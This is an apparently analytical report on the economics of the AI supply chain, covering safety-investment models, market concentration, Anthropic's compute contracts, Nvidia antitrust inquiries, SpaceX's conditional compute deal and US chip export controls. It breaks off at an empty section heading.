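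Changing only this rule removes the backfire from the example. The provider then adds 0.25 and the customer 0.5, so a minimum below 0.75 has no effect. Tsoy also mentions the other model's cost formula and its lack of competing customers, but changing the payment rule is enough to reverse the result.

A start-up that pays list prices is probably closer to the model by Laufer and colleagues, since the provider sets those prices without knowing what the start-up will spend on safety. A large company that tests a finished model and then negotiates a contract is closer to Tsoy's model. A weak rule that applies only to customers is therefore riskier where most of them pay list prices.

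In Tsoy's model, by contrast, regulation can change who does the safety work without changing the level of safety. In the example with eight agencies, requiring the provider to reach a level of 16 would save the firms 4 in total but leave safety at 10. The provider's level would have to exceed 100 before safety rose at all. Subsidising the provider's safety data would also only move work from the agencies to the provider, unless the subsidy was large enough to replace the agencies' work entirely. Subsidising the agencies' data or increasing fines for accidents would raise the agencies' target. If the cost of accidents doubled, the target would rise from 10 to about 14.

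### Who pays for accidents

Tsoy assumes that only customers pay for accidents. This is roughly realistic, since product-liability law is hard to apply to model providers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). That work also argues that a party that could reduce harm but bears none of its cost will invest too little in preventing it.

In Tsoy's model, however, moving part of the existing liability from customers to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover the provider's new costs. This result holds only if the two sides bargain over the customer's safety work as well as the fee, and it covers only costs that one of them already pays. A contract between a provider and an agency doesn't help an injured traveller who can't recover damages from either. If others bore half of the agencies' accident costs, the agencies would lower their target from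 10 to about 7.

Companies may also avoid the cost because consumers find it hard to judge AI products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* gives the example of DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" that could replace human expertise but didn't deliver one. If customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, reputation gives a company little reason to invest in safety.

The finding that competing customers spend more on safety than the industry would choose could also reverse if each customer's safety work helped the others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when one company checks its AI systems, it creates tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use. Each company then has a reason to do too little and wait for the others.

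### Everyday errors, not catastrophes

Tsoy's model covers errors that cost firms money, such as bad advice or offensive answers, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The formula suits accidents common enough that more training data reduces them at a steady rate, and small enough that the company responsible can pay for them.

The model also assumes that access to AI brings only a modest cost advantage, so no firm can use it to drive competitors out of business. Its account of fees is therefore least reliable when exclusion would do the most damage. It further assumes that extra safety work never makes the AI less useful, which rules out the trade-off between safety and performance that drives the race models.

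A catastrophe would also change who bears the loss. Suppose a company worth $50 million could cause a disaster with $10 billion in damage. It can lose at most $50 million, or 0.5% of the damage, so it has almost no financial reason to prevent the other 99.5%. Bargaining over fees can't fix this, because the people who would suffer most of the loss aren't party to the contract.

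## Measurements: how concentrated each input is and how easily it is replaced

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each seller's percentage share and add the results. If three cloud companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the largest then buys the smallest, it rises to 5,800. A market with a single seller scores the maximum of 10,000.

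Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. In the example, this number falls from 2.6 to 1.7 after the purchase. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 until they lowered it in 2023.

### The supply chain on one scale

Akimitsu put most stages of the AI supply chain on this index, using the data available in July 2026.

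| Stage | Index | Equal-sized sellers | What the shares measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 1,149 | 8.7 | Usage on one platform on 20 July 2026 |
| Cloud | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue in 2025 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | Market shares in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Market shares in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC's share in 2025 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 10,000 | 1 | ASML is the only maker |

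The supply chain becomes much more concentrated towards its start, but most public debate about competition in AI is about the models at its end.

The figures differ in quality. The one for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. The largest company had 19% of usage there, and no other reached 16%. But people who use OpenRouter have already made it easy to switch, so they probably spread their requests more widely than a bank that buys directly from one provider.

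For cloud, Akimitsu used revenue as a stand-in for the computing capacity each company owns. The three largest companies had 63% of cloud revenue. Chip ownership is a better guide for AI, and it has become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The memory figure comes from market research that gives the largest of the three makers about 57% of the market, which leaves a little over 20% for each of the other two. For packaging, Akimitsu squared TSMC's 90% share to get 8,100 and ignored the remaining 10%. This makes little difference, since the index would rise only to 8,200 if one firm held all of the rest.

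Accelerators are missing from the table because Akimitsu found only the largest supplier's share, which analysts estimate at 86%. Nvidia's share of AI computing power is lower, at about 60%, and Google's and Amazon's chips make up most of the rest. Squaring the two shares gives 7,400 and 3,600, so the choice of measure matters a lot. The gap may exist because Google and Amazon keep many of their chips for their own data centres, and a survey of sales would miss those. Epoch AI includes them, but warns that most companies don't disclose their sales and that its estimates are often quite uncertain.

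Akimitsu also measured how concentrated mineral supply is, by country rather than by firm. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which gives an index of 9,804. For most of the minerals, refining is more concentrated than mining; rare earths, for example, score 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for refining. Other countries could therefore reduce their dependence by building refineries, although that takes time. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

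### Why models look different by firm and by country

Suppose ten firms each have 10% of a market, and five are American and five Chinese. The index is 1,000 by firm but 5,000 by country. The market for AI models is roughly similar. On OpenRouter in July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of usage and American developers for about 33%, which gives an index of about 5,400 by country.

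Akimitsu found the same gap in the number of leading models that each developer releases. In 2025, the index was only about 490 by firm but about 4,040 by country, as Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. The country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers just 23 models, so part of the rise could disappear as more models come out.

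The firm-level figure is relevant when a single company refuses a customer, who can turn to several others. If a government orders every company under its control to refuse, the country-level figure matters instead.

Spending is a third measure of concentration. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet nearly two-thirds of the money went to Anthropic. Anthropic's share alone would put the index for spending above 4,000. Part of the difference is that Anthropic charges more, but customers chose to pay its prices when they could have used a cheaper model.

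### Other chips and open-weight models

The index measures how a market is divided today, not whether a buyer that lost its supplier could use something else. Akimitsu argues that this limitation matters little for stages such as packaging and lithography, which have few or no substitutes. It matters more for accelerators and models.

Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can do without Nvidia for much of its work. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that by October 2025 Anthropic was running its Claude models on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. It used most of them to answer users' requests. It also used some for training in the evenings, and paused the training during the day, when demand was higher.

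Few other developers have such a choice readily available. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* finds that many leading American and Chinese developers have trained at least one model on Nvidia's chips, but that TPUs are rare outside Google. At least 40% of top models came with no hardware information, so some developers may be more flexible than they appear.

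Chinese chips are a weaker substitute. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years because Chinese factories struggle to make chips in volume and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. A developer that couldn't get Western chips could still train on Chinese ones, but at a higher cost.

Switching from Nvidia to TPUs protects a developer if Nvidia withholds its chips, but not if packaging or memory runs short, since both kinds of chip depend on the same few suppliers.

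A developer refused by a supplier could bid for a lot of other compute. By May 2026, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The leading AI developers used less than half of it, though Epoch calls its estimates of their share tentative. The owners of the rest have their own uses for it, so a developer would have to outbid them.

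Even a temporary refusal to supply chips can harm a developer, because the world's stock of computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI also estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate for a year while one developer's stayed the same, that developer's share would fall by 60%.

For a company that builds on someone else's model, the main fallback is an open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures that Yeni Şafak cites. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

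An average lag of four months would affect some customers more than others. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may lose nothing, while one that needs the best coding model may lose its customers to a competitor that still has it. Falling back on open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to publish weights and on somebody supplying the compute to run them.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

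If a developer can't replace its compute with other compute, it might hire more researchers to design experiments more carefully and waste fewer chips. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a lab that can easily replace one input with the other will buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Their main equation is

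ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant for each lab,

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage, r the price of compute and σ the elasticity. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and labs used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that the two inputs replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of tests it could run at nearly the scale of the lab's best model, because new ideas often need a test that large. A lab whose models take ten times as much compute to train therefore needs ten times as much compute for each test. The compute needed for each test grew faster than the price of compute fell, so tests became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. With this one change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their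 model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace tests at all.

The two answers imply very different leverage for a supplier. If the price of compute doubled, a lab with an elasticity of zero wouldn't cut its research compute per employee at all, while a lab with an elasticity of 2.58 would cut it to a sixth, and the supplier might lose money on the increase. If a supplier withheld 90% of a lab's compute, the CES formula with equal weights implies that the lab would keep 46% of its research output at an elasticity of 2.58 and 10% at an elasticity of zero.

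The data are too limited to show which is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

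Later work has mostly clarified the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the compute labs use to run experiments, to train finished models and to run those models. A shortage of any of these could hold up progress, and a single elasticity can't describe all three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks and leaves a full account of compute's role in research to others.

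*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and software improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. This affects most estimates based on the history of AI. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer has a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it has little, so an economist could easily credit researchers with progress that was only possible because compute was cheap.

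Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead look at how compute affects the "time horizon" published by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Under their assumptions, its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the horizon doubled every six months, halving the growth rate of compute would stretch that to a year. But they also assume that investment in compute drives better algorithms, which rules out the possibility that researchers could keep up the pace without it.

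AI has also started to do research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it contributed nothing before 2025, which was reasonable then. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments needs compute, so a lab that loses compute now loses some of its research labour too. This probably makes a shortage harder to work around than the estimate of 2.58 suggests.

None of these estimates separates safety research from other research. The race models differ on whether safety work also falls short when compute is scarce, and we can't tell from the available measurements which is right.

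### What one buyer depends on

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed public view of one developer's suppliers. According to the version filed on 2 November 2026, the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The table lists the largest deals with fixed amounts. The terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except for the Google amount, which is a newer figure from Rijo.

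| Supplier | Chips | Commitment | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | Google TPUs | About $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
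| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a breach or missed deliveries |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |

The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without a fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. These include deals for more TPUs and for AMD's accelerators.

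Anthropic's computing supply is more concentrated by chip designer than by seller, and more concentrated still by manufacturer. Treating the seven commitments in the table as market shares gives an index of about 1,760, just below the agencies' threshold for high concentration. Grouping them by chip designer raises the index to about 3,740, because Google designed the chips that Broadcom leases and four of the sellers rent out Nvidia's. This figure assumes that all the chips Amazon supplies are its own. Grouping the commitments by manufacturer would bring the index close to 10,000, since TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. The prospectus lists this dependence on Taiwan as a risk, and NDTV Profit lists natural disasters, tension with China, power failures and trade restrictions as possible causes of an interruption.

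Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter of 2026, and it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That was about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. The company said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term supply, and it expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

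Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. If the short-term compute cost 13% more than the same capacity under a long contract, the difference would account for the whole loss. So a developer that loses a supplier can quickly find other compute, even in fairly large amounts, but the higher price can turn a profit into a loss.

Anthropic has responded as hold-up theory would predict. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is building its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. It still needs chips from Broadcom and others, so the project reduces its dependence on cloud companies but not on chip suppliers.

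Anthropic could also absorb some loss of compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, the company spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. It could therefore lose a third of its compute and still serve every customer, if the remaining chips suited the work. The cut would reduce research instead, and the published figures don't show how much of that research concerns safety.

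Financial pressure could also reduce spending on safety. Hindustan Times reports that about $70 billion of the commitments fall due within 12 months, roughly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay. But it owes many of these sums whether or not it uses the compute, and if its revenue fell for long, it would have to cut spending it hasn't already committed to, which could include safety research. The prospectus acknowledges that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

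Some suppliers would suffer too if Anthropic couldn't pay. According to Epoch AI, lenders have put up about $15.2 billion for data centres that will house Anthropic's chips. It also reports that Google has agreed to give conditional support if Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings, stops paying. Broadcom's backing similarly makes payments for the chips more dependable. A supplier that guarantees part of a developer's financing has less to gain from cutting it off.

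### Months or years

A model developer probably has the shortest-lived leverage over the application companies it supplies. A company that is cut off can usually move to another provider within weeks, and open-weight models should match the model it lost in about four months. Finding a substitute would take longer if the withheld model were far ahead of all others.

A cloud company can hurt a developer immediately by withholding capacity, but the damage should fade over a year or two. The developer can buy expensive short-term capacity within months, and ordinary long-term capacity after the usual 12 to 18 months. A start-up that can't afford the short-term price may not survive until long-term capacity is available.

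Nvidia could keep its leverage for longer over a developer that has written all its software for Nvidia's chips. Even a developer that already uses several kinds of chip must wait for replacements to be delivered. Anthropic's first AMD accelerators are due in 2027, and many of the extra TPUs it plans to buy will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

TSMC and the memory makers could withhold supply for years, because the few other producers couldn't replace their output quickly. Whoever controls a data centre's connection to the power grid could do the same. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, Akimitsu notes, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. ASML would be the hardest to replace, though the harm would build up slowly if it refused to supply.

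A supplier's market share is a poor guide to how much Anthropic depends on it. SpaceX has only just entered the top ten cloud suppliers, but at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, it will charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month. That is almost as much as Anthropic spent each month on all its compute in the third quarter. From early 2027, SpaceX can also end the contract with 90 days' notice. ASML, by contrast, is the only supplier in its market but sells nothing to Anthropic.

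## The record: chips and cloud capacity rationed, tied or barred

Google has capped a large customer's use of its models, US officials are investigating whether Nvidia rewarded loyal buyers with more chips, and the US government has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. Outsiders can often find out who imposed the restriction in such cases, what reason they gave and what the buyer did next. It is harder to tell whether a shortage alone would have had the same result, and harder still to tell whether the buyer's safety work changed.

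### Google's cap on Meta

Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report that Mint summarises. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta asked its staff to use fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers measure AI use. Google also limited several other customers, though less severely. Both companies declined to comment (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*).

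There is good evidence that the shortage was real. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a lack of computing power had held back the growth of its cloud business in the first quarter. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google also rents compute from SpaceX, a competitor, for $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year. Google would be unlikely to pay that much if it had idle chips of its own.

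But Google also had a reason to be less generous to Meta than to other customers. The two compete for online advertising, and in 2025 Meta was reportedly considering training Gemini further on its own advertising data to improve its ad targeting. The shortage meant Google had to turn down some orders, but it doesn't explain how Google chose which ones.

Suppose Meta orders 50 units, five other customers order 10 each, and Google has only 80. If Google gives everyone 80% of their order, Meta is short by 10 units and each of the others by 2. Meta's shortfall is five times as large, although Google has treated everyone equally. If Meta instead gets 35 units and the others get 9 each, Meta has received 70% of its order and the others 90%, and Google would need to justify the difference. The reports say that Meta suffered most because its demand was exceptionally high, which is consistent with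 equal treatment, but they give no figures for individual customers.

Meta responded by moving work to its own model, Muse Spark. Some of that work concerned safety. Constantin reports that Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams because it did this better than Meta's Llama models. So a cap imposed for commercial or practical reasons may have reduced a customer's capacity to protect people. However, this work protected users of social networks and was not meant to make Meta's AI models less dangerous, and neither report describes any increase in harmful content. Meta may have cut less important uses first, or Muse Spark may remove such content as well as Gemini did.

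### The Nvidia inquiries

The US Justice Department has been looking into Nvidia's sales practices since 2024. The inquiry began with complaints that Nvidia used its strength in accelerators to keep customers away from other chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. DoJ launches Nvidia antitrust investigation*. It has since widened to cover several of Nvidia's acquisitions and investments. By early December 2026, the department had announced no finding of wrongdoing.

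| What officials have asked about | Reported in | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it delayed orders from customers that also bought rivals' chips | 2024 | Denies it and says it allocates chips fairly |
| Whether it charged those customers more for networking equipment | 2024 | Denies it |
| Whether it structured a deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid a merger review | September 2026 | Says such deals promote innovation and benefit consumers |
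| Whether it offered more chips to buyers of its networking equipment and Groq processors | October 2026 | Declined to comment |
| Whether it could use Hugging Face to harm rivals | October 2026 | Says the platform will stay open to rivals' chips |

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena in its early inquiry. Nvidia denied this and said it had received a request for information, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*. Officials use such requests to decide whether to bring a case.

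Much of the public evidence comes from companies that would benefit if the department acted. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* reports that one competitor accused Nvidia of limiting how many chips a customer could buy unless the customer also bought other products. Another said customers who bought chips and cables together paid less than those who bought only the chips. Some customers feared that Nvidia would raise their prices or cut their supply if they bought elsewhere, though they could fear this even if Nvidia never threatened anyone.

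The alleged surcharge on networking equipment, which connects thousands of accelerators so that they can work on one task, would be a way of raising rivals' costs. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million on Nvidia's networking equipment and is considering buying $20 million of AMD's accelerators. If buying from AMD raises the networking bill by 5%, the cloud company pays an extra $5 million, and AMD would have to cut its price by 25% to make up for it. The surcharge would also make it more expensive for developers to keep a second supplier, so they would depend more on Nvidia.

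Scarcity could explain some of the pattern. Nvidia has acknowledged that it favours customers it thinks will use the chips quickly, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). A customer that orders chips and networking equipment together may be ready to switch on its data centre sooner than one still waiting for cables. Giving that customer more chips could be a sensible way to ration them, an illegal way to sell more networking equipment, or both. Officials could test this by comparing customers whose data centres were equally ready but who used different brands of networking equipment. If Nvidia's networking customers still got more chips, readiness wouldn't explain the difference.

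Groq's case is similar. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the start-up's technology for running AI models and hired its chief executive, but did not buy the company. The Indian Express reports that the Justice Department sent Nvidia a formal demand for information about the deal. If officials find fault with how Nvidia handled the deal, they may fine the company but would probably not undo it. NDTV reports that officials have also asked whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce accelerators to customers who bought Groq processors. If so, Nvidia was using a shortage in one market to win customers in another.

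Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which it expects to complete in the first half of 2027, would give it influence over how open-weight models reach their users. Developers publish models on Hugging Face's website, where millions of people download them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that users won't need Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia could still favour its own hardware in subtler ways, for example by making some models easier to run on it. But developers can copy their weights to another website, so Hugging Face would give Nvidia much less power to exclude anyone than its accelerators do.

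NDTV reports that AMD has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI labs and cloud companies. So if Nvidia did threaten its customers, it failed to keep the biggest ones from buying elsewhere, though a start-up with one small order would be easier to intimidate.

None of the allegations concerns a customer's safety practice. Nvidia prefers customers who can use its chips quickly, which probably means those with a building and enough electricity for them. That preference need not penalise a developer that takes its time over testing, because the developer can run its chips at full capacity and still hold back a finished model for months.

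Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union, France, South Korea and China have also looked into Nvidia. Kirkwood reports that China dropped its investigation after a trade agreement with the United States, which suggests that politics can decide how such a case ends. The fact that an inquiry is open, or has closed quietly, is therefore weak evidence of how the supplier behaved.

### Why cloud companies supply labs that compete with them

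The terms on which cloud companies fund and supply AI labs were largely secret until the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain them. Its January 2025 staff report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

The staff found that the labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some agreements also gave the cloud company exclusive rights or a say in the lab's decisions, and some gave it technical and business information that others couldn't get. They warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and for other developers to get compute. They did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

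Exclusivity has weakened since then. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone for its cloud capacity but now plans to buy Google's TPUs. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute over several suppliers. But spending commitments have grown much larger. Amazon initially invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, according to Fortune (2026). The investors still have access to sensitive information, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus.

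Amazon's finances help explain why it keeps supplying a competitor. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026, based on a valuation that has since more than doubled. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's compute and the stake lost a fifth of that value, Amazon would lose about $15 billion on paper, plus roughly $10 billion a year in sales if it couldn't find another buyer for the capacity. It probably could find one during a shortage, so the fall in the value of its stake would be the main deterrent. Amazon would have to expect very large gains for its own AI products to make cutting Anthropic off worthwhile.

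A lab can run short of compute even when its suppliers want it to succeed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had to limit customers' use of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A forecasting error that large explains the shortage without any withholding by Amazon or Google.

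### A supplier that attached a condition

Anthropic relieved the shortage by renting from another competitor. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to let it use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its Grok models. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, then described something close to conditional supply. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". Musk also claimed the right to take the compute back if a customer's AI harmed humanity.

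The condition also applied to SpaceX's other cloud customers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute*. Musk said he approved the deal after spending time with Anthropic's leaders and being impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. But he named no test that a customer must pass, and Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it is also unclear whether the condition appears in the contract.

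A developer can't easily tell how to meet a condition this vague. If Anthropic spent $100 million on extra testing to protect its supply, it wouldn't know whether that was enough, or whether Musk cared more about something else, such as Claude's political opinions. He had called Anthropic "evil" only three months before the deal. If the condition instead required something specific, such as an outside audit before each release, Anthropic would know what to spend its money on.

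SpaceX had strong commercial reasons to make the deal. Grok didn't need all of Colossus 1, and an analyst told Roytburg that Musk wouldn't want billions of dollars' worth of chips to sit idle. By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

SpaceX might also want the compute back for reasons unrelated to safety. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) quotes Musk warning that SpaceX might need it back "if compute gets super tight". From early 2027, SpaceX can cancel at 90 days' notice without showing that Claude harmed anyone. The safety condition therefore matters mainly before that date, or in an emergency in which 90 days would be too long.

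Cancelling might not cost SpaceX much. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX told the US financial regulator in June that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would lose more than $9 billion if it took three months to find a replacement customer, but almost nothing if one took over immediately at the same price. That makes the threat of cancelling believable, though the chips would go to another developer.

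Anthropic doesn't seem to have been put off. It more than doubled the deal between June and October, from $1.25 billion a month. In May it used the new capacity and other recent deals to double some of its customers' usage limits. None of the accounts of the deal mentions a change in Anthropic's safety work.

The reports on Nvidia, Google and SpaceX also don't describe any case where a supplier cut a developer's chips or capacity because the developer's safety practice was poor. Compute contracts are mostly private, so some may contain safety terms that outsiders can't see.

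### US controls on chips for China

Governments have withheld chips on a much larger scale than any supplier. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export office, says the 2023 controls are meant to restrict China's access to chips critical for military advantage. Scarcity can't explain these controls, since Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell the chips.

The rules have changed repeatedly, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* sets out.

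| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | It covers more chips, countries in the Middle East and Chinese companies' offices abroad |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce that requirement |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows Nvidia to sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese buyers |
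| November 2026 | New rules cover large-scale remote access and sales to five more countries |

Kirkwood reports that under the 2025 arrangement, the US government was to take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. A government that earns money from each sale has a financial reason to approve it, much as a supplier has a financial reason to sell.

Chinese developers have obtained restricted chips in at least three ways, including through legal shipments. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to Chinese companies. If all of them were delivered and were as powerful as the H200, neither of which is certain, they would make up about 4% or 5% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count for May 2026.

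Others were smuggled in. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is about five times the power of Colossus 1 and would equal roughly a million chips of the kind installed there. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with routing about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. NDTV Profit reports that the co-founder's trial will not begin until March 2027. Prosecutors have also sent Nvidia subpoenas in smuggling cases, but they regard it as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. The smuggling cases are separate from the inquiry into Nvidia's sales practices.

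Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, such as Singapore, without importing them. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between two connected sites. The threshold equals about 750 H100 accelerators, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Colossus 1 has almost 300 times as many chips, so the rule affects customers far smaller than a leading developer.

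The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. It thinks Chinese labs may move training to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models.

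To calculate how much compute the controls have denied China, we need to estimate how many chips its developers would have bought without them, as well as count the chips that got through. Suppose Chinese developers have obtained 2 million advanced chips by all routes. They have lost half their supply if they would otherwise have bought 4 million, but only a fifth if they would have bought 2.5 million. Chinese-made chips have replaced some of the missing capacity, though less efficiently. The controls haven't kept Chinese developers from building strong models, since they released almost half of the world's leading ones in 2025, but they might have released even stronger ones with more compute.

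The rule's main tests are where a customer has its headquarters and how much compute it uses, so a Chinese lab needs a licence however careful it is about safety. Officials decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and could in principle take safety into account. But the rule's stated purpose is to protect US national security and foreign policy, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed the international safety commitments that governments arranged in Seoul in May 2024, but eight months later the United States put it on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping China's military. A Chinese developer therefore has little reason to think that better safety work would get it more chips.

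### What happened to safety at Chinese labs

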